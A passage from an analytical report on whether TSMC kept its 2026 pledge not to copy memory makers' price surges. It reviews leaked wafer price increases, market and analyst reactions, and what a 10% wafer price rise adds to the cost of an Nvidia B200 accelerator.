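The most damaging evidence against Wei's explanation comes from inside TSMC. Culpan's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* quotes anonymous sources who say senior managers had been telling sales staff since early 2026 to find ways to charge more. The managers reportedly said TSMC had watched the memory makers enjoy higher prices and wanted to do the same, and they told staff to justify the increases by citing TSMC's technical strengths. If this is right, Wei was publicly citing the memory makers as a warning while his managers were telling staff to follow their example.

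TSMC replied that its pricing was "strategic, not opportunistic". That doesn't contradict Culpan's account, because a company can describe a price increase it has planned for months as strategic.

Huang, like Wei, had ruled out only fourfold and fivefold rises, and PC Gamer asked about twofold or threefold ones. Smaller rises could still lift TSMC's margin a lot. At a gross margin of 67.7%, $100 of sales costs $32.30 to produce. If costs and volumes stayed the same, TSMC could reach 80% by raising prices about 62%, and it could match Micron's 86% by charging 2.3 times as much. A fourfold rise would give it a margin of 92%. Wei could therefore get everything he said he envied and still keep his word about the size of increases, so the promise does little to support the talk of trust.

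Sceptics can go further and argue that gradual increases are simply the most profitable kind. Suppose a customer spends $100 a year on wafers that cost TSMC $33 to make, and buys the same number every year whatever the price:

| Price path | TSMC's gross profit over 5 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Up 10% a year for five years, then flat | $507 | $1,147 |
| Up 50% for two years, then back to the old price | $435 | $770 |
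| Fourfold for two years, then back to the old price | $935 | $1,270 |

Gradual increases easily beat a temporary 50% rise, and they leave the customer permanently paying 61% more. No single increase resembles what the memory makers did.

Holding back beats a fourfold price rise only if the rise drives customers away. Over ten years, the two options break even if TSMC loses roughly a fifth of its later business (15% if its costs stay the same when the orders go, 23% if they fall in proportion). Counting early profits as worth more than later ones would raise these figures. A loss on that scale seems plausible because the customers include some of the richest companies in the world. But the sceptical argument then depends on trust being worth something, since TSMC would do better to copy the memory makers if customers would stay regardless.

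Hariharan's argument that leading-edge foundries should earn more than memory makers in the long run, a premise Wei did not dispute, points in the same direction. He has a point about competition, since three large companies make most of the world's DRAM and TSMC is well ahead of everyone at the leading edge. But the long run includes years like 2023, when Micron was losing money on its products, so TSMC may already earn more on average even though it earned less in 2026. The argument supports a high and steady margin for TSMC but gives it no particular reason to match the memory makers at the top of their cycle.

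The various explanations make different predictions about how TSMC would raise its prices:

| Explanation | Notice | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okun's unwritten deal | Long, so customers can plan | Close to the increase in costs | When costs rise, even if demand is weak |
| Carlton's rationing | Depends on each customer's negotiations | Small for old customers, and uneven between customers | Fairly regular, with no jump when the shortage is worst |
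| Fairness | Long, with a reason attached | No more than customers will believe costs have risen | After a visible increase in costs |
| Fear of rivals | Long, preferably with assurances about later years | Too small to make switching worthwhile | Gentlest while customers are choosing a foundry |
| Gradual profit-taking | Long enough to avoid a revolt | Modest each year, but more than costs over time | Every year that customers will bear it |

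TechSpot's *TSMC plans up to 10% price increases on advanced and mature nodes* reports a rise of up to 10% from the start of 2027. That would fit almost every row, so one round of increases can't settle which explanation is right. Several rounds could, because the gross margin should stay roughly level under Okun's deal, as prices follow costs, but climb under gradual profit-taking.

TSMC's margin has climbed from over 40% to over 60%, which suggests profit-taking, although TSMC attributed the latest rise, in the second quarter of 2026, mainly to lower costs and fuller factories. Most likely, TSMC wants to make much more money but is raising prices slowly because it will need the same customers in ten years. If so, its promise not to imitate the memory makers is fairly believable, but customers can expect more than one price increase.

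## Checking the pledge against the prices that followed

The first report of a TSMC price increase after the shareholders' meeting appeared on 23 June 2026, nineteen days after Wei spoke, and more reports followed until late November. These reports don't show that TSMC changed course, because it had been raising prices for years, and in May the press had already described its increase for 2027.

### Price rises before the pledge

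TSMC's largest reported increase came in 2021, during the previous chip shortage. It had already stopped giving discounts to big customers such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD, according to the hardware site TechPowerUp, and then it raised its quoted prices. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Hikes Price of Chip Production* relayed a DigiTimes report of increases of up to 10% on 7nm and newer nodes and 20% on 16nm and older ones, for orders due from December. The Taiwanese news group UDN also reported 20% for the older nodes but 7% to 9% for 7nm and 5nm, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Raises 7nm & 5nm Chip Prices By Up To 10%*.

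For early 2023, Nikkei reported a price rise of 5% to 8%, and TechPowerUp noted that TSMC had contacted customers well in advance. *TSMC to Raise Wafer Prices by 10% in 2025, Customers Seemingly Agree* cites a Morgan Stanley note that estimated a 2025 rise of up to 10% on the 4nm and 5nm nodes, which would have taken a 4nm wafer from $18,000 to almost $20,000.

| Prices from | Nodes | Reported rise | Origin of the figure |
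|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 7nm and newer | 7–10% | Taiwanese press |
| December 2021 | 16nm and older | 20% | Taiwanese press |
| Early 2023 | Not broken down | 5–8% | Nikkei |
| 2025 | 5nm and 4nm | up to 10% | Morgan Stanley |
| January 2026 | 5nm and newer | 3–10% | Taiwanese press and a leaker |

The range for 2026 is wide because the leaked figures differed. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Flags 3–5% Price Hikes for Sub-5nm in 2026* (2025) cited Taiwanese newspapers, which also reported that TSMC had been notifying customers since September. Four days later, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Notifies Clients of 8–10% Sub-5nm Hike in 2026* (2025) cited a leaker's post that gave roughly double the figure.

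Both could be partly right, since different customers face different increases. DigiTimes had reported increases of 5% for phone processors, 7% for PC and server processors and 10% for large AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes*. Customers who also bought older nodes could get better terms. Any single percentage for TSMC's price rise is therefore at best an average, and a leaked figure may be one customer's quote.

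In March, TrendForce stated that TSMC had raised prices across its 5nm, 4nm, 3nm and 2nm nodes, which is the closest thing to confirmation of the 2026 increase. SMM's *TSMC and Samsung Have Raised Prices for Wafer Toll Processing* (2026), a bulletin for the tin market, reported this finding but gave no percentage.

TSMC had already told customers to expect a price rise every year through 2029, according to Mishra's *TSMC to Raise Advanced Chip Prices 3%-10% From 2026*. According to AI Brief (2026), TrendForce reported on 27 May 2026 that TSMC had told customers to budget for up to 15% more on 3nm in the second half of the year and another 5% to 10% in 2027. GMT8 Press' *AI chip demand is too hot!* gave the same figures. Its headline said TSMC had announced the increase, but the article relied on unnamed sources.

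The 15% increase would be larger than any advanced-node increase in the table, and it would take effect mid-year. The figure is also poorly supported, because later reports put the rise on advanced nodes at 5% to 10%. The 2027 figure, however, is the same as the one Nikkei reported two months later. A customer who followed the trade press therefore had a good estimate of the 2027 increase eight days before Wei answered the shareholder's question.

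### What customers heard from June to November

On 23 June Culpan reported that the increase covered 7nm and every newer node, not only 3nm. Those nodes brought in 75% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the first quarter, compared with 25% for 3nm alone. His sources gave conflicting figures for the increase, mostly between 5% and 10%, and he suspected that it varied by customer, node and product. Some increases had already started. Where they hadn't, TSMC had told customers to include the higher cost in their purchase orders.

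TSMC had been warning customers about the price increase since around its technology symposium in April, but some were still surprised that it included 7nm. The increases reported for 2025 and 2026 were for 5nm and newer nodes, so companies on 7nm had probably not faced one since 2023.

The 7nm increase is also hard to justify by cost. TSMC has made 7nm wafers since 2018 and has probably written off much of the equipment. Scarcity is a more likely explanation, because TSMC was sharing capacity between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines, and a machine making 7nm wafers can't be used at the same time for the scarcer 5nm and 3nm wafers.

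On 13 July, 赵's *报道：台积电已通知客户，成熟制程2027年1月起涨价、预计涨幅为个位数百分比* relayed an Economic Daily News report that several chip designers had received notice of a price increase on TSMC's mature nodes from January 2027, the first on those nodes in over three years. The designers expected a single-digit percentage increase, with final prices due in the fourth quarter.

AI demand for power-management chips was only part of the reason. TSMC had also reduced the supply of mature wafers. In TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026), Liu Pei-chen of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research explains that TSMC had shifted production capacity away from mature nodes because advanced nodes were in such short supply.

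In the most detailed report, published on 21 July, Nikkei said TSMC would raise base prices on advanced nodes by 5% to 10% from the start of 2027, depending on the customer and the product, and on mature nodes by up to 10%. TSMC opened negotiations in June, finished them in July and delayed the increase until January to give customers time to prepare. According to 中央社's *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026), Nikkei's sources attributed the rise to the cost of materials, equipment and factories abroad.

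Those costs don't explain the 10% to 15% surcharge that Nikkei reported on extra high-performance chips. An extra wafer costs TSMC about as much to make as one the customer had already committed to buy, so the surcharge mostly reflects the shortage, although it also gives customers a reason to forecast their orders honestly.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* gets its 25% figure by adding the highest base rise to the highest surcharge. The total is 26.5% if the surcharge applies to the new base price. Only wafers beyond the number a customer committed to buy would cost that much more. A customer that committed to 10,000 wafers and bought 12,000 would pay 12% to 13% more per wafer on average.

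In September DigiTimes reported a smaller increase of 3% to 6% from January 2027, with the largest rises on 2nm and 3nm, according to 杨's *报道：台积电明年1月起上调晶圆代工价格3%至6%，订单能见度延伸至2030年*. In late August the same site had asked in a headline whether TSMC would raise prices on every node by 10% to 15%.

DigiTimes reports that a 3nm customer would pay at most 6% more, while Nikkei reports at least 5% more, so their ranges barely overlap. Nikkei's range agrees with the reports from May and June and with bank forecasts, though all of these may come from the same few people. DigiTimes doesn't habitually guess low, since its range of 5% to 10% for 2026 was above the 3% to 5% in other Taiwanese reports. A customer without a quote would still be safer budgeting for the top of Nikkei's range, because if prices rise less than that, its budget will only be slightly too large.

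Press reports of large price increases prompted a question at the quarterly results call on 15 October. Wei replied that prices would vary by technology and factory. He also called TSMC's pricing flexible, according to SETN, but did not deny the reports or give a number.

Location matters because a customer can pay more even if the price of a Taiwanese wafer doesn't change. In 2025 Tom's Hardware put the premium for wafers from Arizona at roughly 15%, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, put the extra cost of American chips at 5% to 20%. So Wei was describing an existing practice. It may soon affect more customers, because a second Arizona fab is due to start production in 2027, and it would help them to ask which factory a quote refers to.

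Twelve days later, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reported that TSMC was considering raising the price of its CoWoS packaging by up to 20%, citing TrendForce and its supply-chain sources. TSMC has not confirmed this, and the report doesn't say that the company had made a decision. In *TSMC To Raise 3nm & 5nm Prices By Up To 8%*, Zuhair had already described a packaging increase as part of an earlier round of price increases.

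The highest figures appeared on 17 November, when chip designers told Taiwan's Commercial Times that they had received notices of 2027 price increases of 10% to more than 20%. 东方财富网's *芯片设计业者：已接获台积电等晶圆厂调价通知 涨幅从10％至逾20％不等* (2026) gives this range for foundries in general and says only that TSMC is among those raising prices. Readers could easily attribute the range to TSMC because the headline names it.

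In *晶圓代工明年再漲價 漲幅最高逾2成*, 黃 (2026) pointed out that the range was well above what Nikkei had reported in July. One likely reason is that other foundries, such as UMC and Vanguard, had been raising mature-node prices faster than TSMC. Another is that TSMC's notices may have been the final versions of the ones it sent in July, since it was due to settle its mature-node prices in the fourth quarter.

TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) also cites a TrendForce forecast that wafer prices will rise 5% to 20% in 2027. The forecast covers the whole foundry industry, with the steepest rises on 8-inch wafers, which only older factories use, so it is weak evidence of what TSMC will charge for an AI chip.

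| Reported in 2026 | Nodes | Size | Notice given | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May | 3nm | up to 15% | At least five weeks | Second half of 2026 | Anonymous |
| 23 June | 7nm and newer | about 5–10% | Warnings from about April | Some already under way | Anonymous |
| 13 July | Mature | Single digits | Over five months | January 2027 | Anonymous chip designers |
| 21 July | 7nm and newer | 5–10%, plus 10–15% on extra HPC volume | About five months | Start of 2027 | Anonymous |
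| 21 July | 12nm, 16nm, 28nm and older | up to 10% | About five months | Start of 2027 | Anonymous |
| 23 September | All, with 2nm and 3nm highest | 3–6% | At least three months | January 2027 | Anonymous suppliers |
| 15 October | Varies by technology and factory | No figure | None stated | None stated | TSMC (Wei) |
| 27 October | CoWoS packaging | up to 20%, under consideration | None stated | None stated | Anonymous |
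| 17 November | Several foundries, no TSMC figure | 10% to over 20% | Six weeks or more | First quarter of 2027 | Anonymous chip designers |

### What remains unconfirmed

The only row sourced to TSMC contains no percentage. In its "strategic, not opportunistic" reply to Culpan in June, TSMC began by saying that it does not comment on pricing and ended by promising to keep working with customers and "sell our value to them". A spokesperson gave Reuters the same answer about the Nikkei report in July, according to The Standard.

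Culpan took TSMC's reply as a tacit admission, which seems too strong because a company that never discusses prices would say the same about a false rumour. Some outlets reported the leaks as official news. For example, 何 (2026) wrote in *台積電明年晶圓代工價漲5%至10% 因應成本帶動股價潛力* that TSMC had announced the 2027 increase, which it had not.

Still, a price increase is very likely. Several newsrooms reported one, citing both customers and suppliers, and Wei did not deny it when he had the chance. In a September report on 2027, TrendForce, a named source, listed higher prices among the reasons for TSMC's good prospects, according to 黃 (2026) in *台積電傳2027年再漲一波！晶圓代工最高喊漲6% 蘋果成本壓力升溫*.

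It is much less clear whether customers face one increase or two. Culpan reported that advanced-node prices were already rising in June 2026, while Nikkei reported that TSMC would wait until January 2027. They may be describing the same round, since both give 5% to 10% for the same nodes. A wafer takes months to make, so an order placed in the summer or autumn for delivery in January could already carry the 2027 price. But the May report describes two steps, and Culpan expected the increases he reported to add to TSMC's revenue in the second half of 2026. If there were two steps at the rates Culpan and Nikkei reported, a 3nm customer would pay 10% to 21% more in early 2027 than in early 2026, rather than 5% to 10%.

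### Why higher revenue per wafer doesn't prove a price rise

TSMC keeps its wafer prices secret, but dividing the wafer revenue in its accounts by the number of wafers it ships gives an average price. A rise in this average doesn't prove that TSMC is charging more for the same wafers, because the average also rises when customers move to newer, more expensive nodes, even if every price stays the same.

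The rumoured prices that Tom's Hardware collected in 2025 show how large this effect can be. They were $16,000 for a 5nm wafer, $18,000 to $20,000 for a 3nm wafer and $30,000 for a 2nm wafer. Suppose a foundry sells 600 5nm wafers at $16,000 and 400 3nm wafers at $19,000 in one year, for an average of $17,200. If it sells 400 5nm wafers, 450 3nm wafers and 150 2nm wafers at the same prices the next year, its average rises to $19,450. That 13% increase is more than the top of Nikkei's range for base prices, even though the price of each type of wafer stayed the same.

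TSMC's sales were shifting toward 2nm wafers in 2026. In the second quarter, 2nm made up 3% of its wafer revenue, 3nm 30%, 5nm 33% and 7nm 11%, according to 何. The 2nm share rose to 8% in the third quarter. If the rumoured prices are right and sales of the other nodes didn't change, the growth in 2nm alone would have raised the average price of an advanced wafer by about 3% in three months. Moving production to Arizona would also raise the average.

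Revenue above forecast is no better as evidence. In July, TSMC predicted third-quarter revenue of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion, and it took in $46.7 billion. But it knew its prices when it made the forecast, so the extra revenue probably came from selling more wafers or a more expensive mix of them.

A proper test of the pledge would compare what one customer paid for the same node from the same factory in two different years. TSMC and its customers keep those prices confidential, which makes the leaks important.

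### How TSMC did on each reading

The table below takes each report at face value and asks whether the increase would break the pledge.

| Reported increase | Broad reading: no rise | Narrow reading: speed | Narrow reading: size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3nm, up to 15%, mid-2026 | Broken | Doubtful | Kept |
| 7nm, about 5–10%, mid-2026 | Broken | Probably broken for some customers | Kept |
| All nodes, up to 10%, January 2027 | Broken | Kept | Kept |
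| Surcharge on extra volume, 2027 | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| CoWoS, up to 20%, if it happens | Broken, if the pledge covers packaging | Depends on notice | Kept |

On the broad reading, TSMC broke its promise within three weeks if Culpan is right, or will break it in January if only the 2027 reports are right. TSMC will have kept the promise in that sense only if all these reports are wrong.

TSMC kept well within the pledge's limit on the size of price increases. In the worst case, a 3nm customer pays 15% more from mid-2026 and another 10% from January, a combined increase of 26.5%. With the full surcharge, its extra wafers cost about 45% more than before. That increase is painful, but DRAM buyers had faced one as large in a single quarter.

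The longer record supports the same conclusion. If TSMC carried out every price increase reported since 2021, a 5nm wafer will cost roughly 20% to 60% more in 2027 than it did before December 2021, not counting any separate increase in mid-2026. A price rising 10% a year takes between 14 and 15 years to quadruple.

The limit on speed is harder to assess, because Wei never said how much notice a customer should get. TSMC finished negotiating the January 2027 increase about five months ahead. Customers had about four months' notice of the 2026 increase, so TSMC gave slightly more warning during the worst of the shortage than it had before.

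The 7nm increase is the hardest to reconcile with the narrow reading. Customers had little reason to expect it, because the node is old and earlier rounds of increases had apparently not included it. Some learned that the higher prices had already taken effect or were about to. A company in that position would reasonably call the increase sudden.

In TSMC's defence, it had been warning customers in general since about April. Culpan also doesn't say that the customers surprised by the 7nm increase were the ones already paying more. And if the rise really started in January 2027, as Nikkei reported, customers had about six months to adjust. But the fact that the warnings began before 4 June doesn't help TSMC, because "we're not that kind of company" was a claim about how TSMC behaves as well as what it would do next.

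TSMC probably raised prices for some 7nm customers faster than the pledge allowed, though by a modest amount, and 7nm brings in only about a tenth of its wafer revenue. If Wei meant to rule out only increases that are both sudden and several-fold, this increase didn't break the pledge.

The November notices could change the assessment. If TSMC agreed on a 5% to 10% increase with a customer in July and then asked for 20% in November, six weeks before the new price applied, that would be a much clearer breach than anything on 7nm. No such case has been reported, but a customer who received a notice that month can check it against the July quote.

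## Reading the reactions of customers, investors and analysts

If customers, investors and analysts had expected TSMC to freeze prices, their reactions should show it. Bank analysts provide the best evidence because they forecast TSMC's prices directly, and they expected prices to rise. Share prices are a poor guide because chip shares were swinging sharply for other reasons. Customers know the most about what TSMC charges, but they also have the strongest reasons to keep quiet.

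### What the share price can show

If investors had been counting on a 5% price rise, and Wei had convinced them that it would never come, TSMC's shares should have fallen by several per cent relative to other chip shares. TSMC's latest gross margin in early June was about 66%, so such a rise would have increased its gross profit by about 7.5% if costs and volumes stayed the same.

TSMC's shares in Taipei fell just over 1% on 4 June, in line with the market, according to the Reuters story in The Standard. The Taiex, Taiwan's main share index, closed down 1.68%, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close down 1.68%* (2026). Traders had some time to react, since DIGITIMES published Wei's answer in a headline at 12:08 and the exchange closes at 13:30.

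TSMC's US-listed shares are a better test, because New York opened hours after he spoke. They were down about 2% before the opening bell, as the Miami Herald reported, but that was part of a wider fall in chip shares. By the close they were up 1.85% at $444.76, according to ETtoday新聞雲's *美股冰火二重天！道瓊漲874點、費半跌299點 台積電ADR翻紅* (2026). The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks large chip companies listed in the US, fell more than 2%.

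TSMC may have beaten the index only because disappointing results from Broadcom, another chip company, pulled the index down, so the gap doesn't show that investors liked what Wei said. Nvidia rose 1.97%, almost exactly as much as TSMC. A price freeze would have moved money from TSMC to Nvidia, its largest customer, so if investors had believed in one, TSMC would probably have done worse than Nvidia.

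Share prices a day later are no better a guide to how investors reacted to the pledge. On 5 June the chip index fell 10.26%, its worst day since March 2020, and TSMC's US-listed shares fell 6.69%. *漲多現賣壓! 美股費半暴跌逾10%疫情來最慘、台積電ADR跌6.69%* (張, 2026) attributes the falls to fears of an interest-rate rise and to profit-taking after the AI rally.

| Trading day | TSMC | Index | TSMC compared with the index |
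|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June, Taipei | down just over 1% | down 1.68% | Slightly better |
| 4 June, New York | up 1.85% | down over 2% | About 4 points better |
| 5 June, New York | down 6.69% | down 10.26% | 3.6 points better |
| 21 July, Taipei | up 3.88% | up 4.20% | 0.3 points worse |
| 21 July, New York | up 5.55% | up 5.21% | 0.3 points better |

The last two rows cover the day Nikkei reported the 2027 price increase. The German investor magazine Der Aktionär connected the two events in *Chip-Riese mit Preismacht* (Schlegel, 2026), which presented TSMC as a chip giant with pricing power and rising shares.

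TSMC's shares rose, but Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan shares close up 4.20%* (2026) shows that the Taipei market as a whole rose more. TSMC makes up roughly 40% of the Taiex, so the rest of the market must have risen by about 4.4%. The Taiex's gain was its largest ever in points for a single day, and dealers credited chip rallies in the United States and South Korea, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiex posts biggest point gain ever on strong tech stock rebound* (2026). Many Taipei investors may not have seen the Nikkei report before the market closed, since 金融界's *最高涨价10%！台积电美股盘前大涨* (2026), which relayed it to Chinese readers, appeared five hours later.

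New York investors had the whole session to respond, but TSMC's shares beat the chip index by only a third of a percentage point, according to the closing figures in 余's *台股盤前／AI回神費半狂飆逾5%！台指夜盤衝586點 台股今有望延續反彈*. A gap that small could easily be chance. 黃 reported double-digit gains for big memory makers, which would not obviously benefit from more expensive TSMC wafers.

Chip shares were simply recovering from a slump. By 17 July the index had fallen more than 20% from its late-June high (張, 2026, *晶片股止跌回升吹反攻號角！美股費半漲5.21% 台積電ADR漲逾5％*). TSMC's shares began to recover in Taipei on 20 July, a day before the Nikkei report, according to *Taiwan shares extend losses but TSMC bounces back* (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

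The weak response on 21 July is still slightly informative. If investors had believed since June that TSMC would freeze its prices, news of a rise of up to 10% should have lifted its shares much more than those of the rest of the industry. But the trade press had been reporting price increases since May, so by late July the news was no surprise. The shares had fallen despite those earlier reports, closing in New York on 20 July at about $402, almost 10% below their close on the day of the shareholders' meeting.

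Shareholders weren't obviously unhappy with Wei's approach to prices. TSMC's Taipei shares had risen from NT$950 to NT$2,425 in the year before the meeting. But in 2026 they had risen much less than memory shares. By early June, Micron was up more than 200% for the year and TSMC about 40%, which may be why a shareholder asked about prices.

### What the analysts expected

Analysts' forecasts are easier to interpret because they are about prices. On 13 July 赵 reported that the Japanese bank Nomura expected TSMC to charge 5% to 10% more for 2nm, 3nm and 5nm wafers in 2027. Nomura also thought the increases could grow and spread further. On 22 July TrendForce, citing Barron's, reported that JPMorgan expected a rise of 8% to 10% on advanced nodes. Morgan Stanley reportedly expected 5% to 10% as well.

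So none of these banks was planning for a freeze or for anything like what had happened to memory. They either read Wei's remarks narrowly or ignored them.

JPMorgan's forecast is the most interesting of these because its analyst, Gokul Hariharan, had asked Wei the question about profitability on 16 July. Within a week, the press reported that JPMorgan expected an increase in the upper half of Nikkei's range. The bank evidently didn't take Wei's answer as a promise to hold prices.

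Alternatively, analysts may have understood Wei's June pledge as a price freeze but doubted he would keep it. Their forecasts would look the same either way.

The narrow reading is more likely, though the choice of explanation makes little difference to a customer's budget. The trade press was already citing price increases of 5% to 10% for 2027 before Wei spoke, and Nomura gave the same range five weeks later, so his remarks don't seem to have lowered expectations.

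The Nomura and JPMorgan forecasts shouldn't count as independent confirmation that prices will rise, because Nomura's range is identical to the one that had already leaked. JPMorgan's range is slightly different, which suggests that it did some of its own analysis. A customer budgeting for $100 million of wafers would pay $3 million more at the low end of JPMorgan's range than at the low end of Nomura's. A customer that orders more than it committed to could pay more than either bank expects, because of the surcharge on extra volume.

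JPMorgan said TSMC was raising prices to protect its margins while paying for expensive factories abroad, including in the United States. That is closer to Okun's unwritten deal, in which a seller passes on its costs, than to taking advantage of a shortage. If JPMorgan is right, the 2027 increase shouldn't raise TSMC's gross margin much.

金融界 also reported that several unnamed people in the industry called the increase relatively mild. It was relatively mild by the standards of 2026. 赵 cites TrendForce data showing that foundry prices generally rose by an average of 5% to 15% in the first half of the year, with another round of increases on the way. But the people 金融界 cited could have been suppliers, competitors or investors, so their view doesn't show that TSMC's customers were content.

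### Whether Intel gains

Intel sells processors of its own design and also runs a foundry. Two reactions that seem to contradict each other about Intel mostly concern different businesses. According to the headline of Li's DIGITIMES article, TSMC's increase gives Intel "fresh pricing room", while JPMorgan expects Intel to gain little.

Li's article is about the prices Intel charges. AMD, its main rival in PC and server processors, relies on TSMC to make its chips. If AMD passes the higher cost of its wafers on to customers, Intel can charge more without becoming less competitive with AMD. The headline overstates this, because the article describes it only as something people in the industry were discussing.

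The benefit is also likely to be modest. Wafers are only part of what a processor costs, so AMD could absorb a 10% increase or pass it on with a much smaller rise in its own prices. Intel is a TSMC customer too, and will pay more for the chips it has made there. And it may not have needed the help. 金融界 lists Intel and AMD among the companies that had already raised prices in 2026. (It calls them all foundries, which AMD is not, so it's unclear which of Intel's prices it means.)

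Writing about Intel's foundry, JPMorgan expected TSMC to keep its lead in advanced manufacturing with its upcoming A16 and A14 nodes, so higher prices wouldn't send many customers to Intel. This seems right as far as price goes, since saving 10% on wafers hardly justifies moving a design to another foundry, especially if the chip ends up slower or uses more power.

Packaging could be an exception. A customer can keep buying TSMC's wafers and have Intel package them. If TSMC goes ahead with the CoWoS price increase it was reportedly considering, some customers could move their packaging to Intel without redesigning their processors for another foundry. Intel may therefore have more to gain from higher packaging prices than from higher wafer prices.

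### Why customers' public remarks are weak evidence

Coverage of the 2027 increase includes little comment on prices from named customers. TrendForce lists seven companies that the increase would affect, including Nvidia and Apple, but quotes none of them.

TrendForce cites two websites on how the price increase could affect Apple, though neither is evidence of what Apple itself thinks. TweakTown thought Apple could be among the hardest hit, and the Chinese site MyDrivers estimated that Apple's cost per processor could rise by $10 to $20. That estimate combines TSMC's price increase with the cost of moving to 2nm, which Apple would have paid anyway. MyDrivers also suggested that TSMC might count the A20 Pro, a phone processor, as high-performance computing (HPC) and add the surcharge. That would be surprising, since TSMC doesn't count phone chips as HPC.

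Nvidia and Intel executives were in Taipei for the Computex trade show in the week of the shareholders' meeting, and they praised Taiwan's central role in the supply chain, according to The Standard. AMD's Lisa Su came closer to the subject of prices in 2025, before the pledge, when she remarked on the extra cost of making chips in America.

A customer short of wafers has good reason not to complain in public, because TSMC has plenty of other buyers for them. Suppose a company has committed to 10,000 3nm wafers and now needs 12,000. At the rumoured price of about $19,000 each, a 10% increase on the whole order would cost it about $23 million. If it couldn't get the extra 2,000 wafers, it would lose the sales of all the chips made from them, which for AI accelerators would be worth far more.

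There is no evidence here that TSMC punishes customers for criticising it, but even a small risk of losing wafers could outweigh anything a customer might achieve by complaining. The growing assertiveness that Chen's sources noticed in TSMC in October has probably made customers more wary of speaking out.

A chip designer that complains about wafer prices also warns its own shareholders that its profits may suffer. If it says it can easily afford the increase, it weakens its position in the next negotiation with TSMC. Declining to comment avoids both problems, and praising TSMC's technology is even safer.

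Anonymous customers can be franker, but they may have reasons to exaggerate. A chip designer about to raise its own prices would benefit if its buyers read that foundries are charging 20% more. Another might leak a high quote, hoping bad publicity will bring it down. Culpan's report that some customers were surprised by the 7nm increase is more convincing than most, partly because it is specific and partly because companies gain little by admitting they failed to plan.

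The most useful public statements would probably come from customers' earnings calls. Companies listed in the US can get into legal trouble for misleading investors, so a lowered margin forecast blamed on foundry prices would be much stronger evidence than praise at a trade show. A customer's decision to move a major product to Samsung or Intel would be stronger still, because it is expensive and hard to reverse. Most customers couldn't leave TSMC by 2027, so staying that year won't show that they are happy with the price.

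## Estimating what a wafer price rise adds to the cost of an AI chip

A 10% rise in TSMC's wafer prices would add roughly $90 to $115 to the cost of making a B200, an Nvidia AI accelerator that sells for $30,000 to $40,000. Memory prices and Nvidia's own margin matter more to anyone budgeting for AI chips. The same rise hurts small companies that design cheap chips much more, because wafer costs take up a far larger share of their revenue.

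### From a wafer to a finished accelerator

The calculation has five steps:

1. Work out how many whole chips fit on a wafer.
2. Multiply by the yield, which is the share of chips that work.
3. Divide the wafer price by the number of working chips.
4. Multiply by the number of chips in the accelerator.
5. Add packaging, memory and other parts, with an allowance for accelerators that fail during packaging.

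The simplest way to do the first step, which the chip-industry website AnySilicon gives, is to divide the area of the wafer by the area of the chip. A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so it would hold 88 chips of 800 square millimetres. That is far too many, because the wafer is round and the chips are rectangular, and the ones that overlap the edge are useless. A common correction subtracts the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square chip:

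chips per wafer = πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and S is the chip's area in square millimetres. For this wafer and chip, the result is 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole chips.

The formula is an approximation. De Vries (2005), in *Investigation of gross die per wafer formulas*, compared several versions with exact counts and found that the count depends on the shape of the chip as well as its area. The outermost few millimetres of a wafer are also unusable, and leaving out 3 mm all round lowers the count from 64 to 61. AnySilicon warns that forgetting the gaps between chips, where the saw cuts, can inflate the count by 5% to 10%, but that applies to small chips. With chips this big, gaps a tenth of a millimetre wide would take up less than 1% of the area. So 64 is slightly too high, but using 61 would raise the cost per chip by only 5%.

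Yield matters more, and it falls as chips get bigger because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge give an example where 99.5% of square millimetres are free of defects. Almost all 2-square-millimetre chips would work, but fewer than 2% of 800-square-millimetre chips would. A 60% yield at the larger size requires about 99.94% of square millimetres to be free of defects.

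The research group Epoch AI has published the inputs for a real accelerator, the B200. It contains two chips of about 800 square millimetres, which TSMC makes on a version of its 4nm process. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs $17,000 and that the yield is between 40% and 70%, most likely 60%. At 60%, a wafer holds about 38 working chips, which cost $443 each, or $885 for the pair. A 10% rise in the wafer price adds $89 to the cost of the pair.

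| Case | Wafer price | Yield | Cost of two working chips | A 10% rise adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200, most likely yield | $17,000 | 60% | $885 | $89 |
| B200, lowest yield | $17,000 | 40% | $1,328 | $133 |
| B200, highest yield | $17,000 | 70% | $759 | $76 |
| Two chips of the same size on 3nm | $19,500 | 75% | $812 | $81 |

The last row is a rough guide to accelerators on 3nm, the node Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a related dataset gives both $19,000 and $20,000 as its central price for a 3nm wafer, so the row uses the midpoint, $19,500. At a 75% yield, each working chip costs about $406. The yield, chip size and number of chips are assumptions, though the yield falls within the 50% to 85% range that Epoch AI considers typical of advanced nodes.

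Neither TSMC nor Nvidia publishes these figures, so even the sourced inputs are outsiders' estimates. The answer doesn't change much across the four cases, with a 10% rise adding between $76 and $133 to the cost of a chip.

Packaging failures raise the figure slightly. When an accelerator fails its tests after packaging, the chips and memory inside it can't be recovered, so their cost is spread over the accelerators that work. Epoch AI's estimate of these losses implies that about 79% of B200s work after packaging. Each working B200 therefore bears the cost of about 1.26 pairs of chips, and a 10% wafer price rise adds about $114 to its cost.

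### Why memory and Nvidia's margin matter more

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks the total down as follows. The figure for other parts is the total minus the rest.

| Part of a B200 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | $2,900 |
| Advanced packaging | $1,100 |
| Chips and memory lost in packaging | about $1,000 |
| Two processor chips | $900 |
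| Other parts | about $500 |

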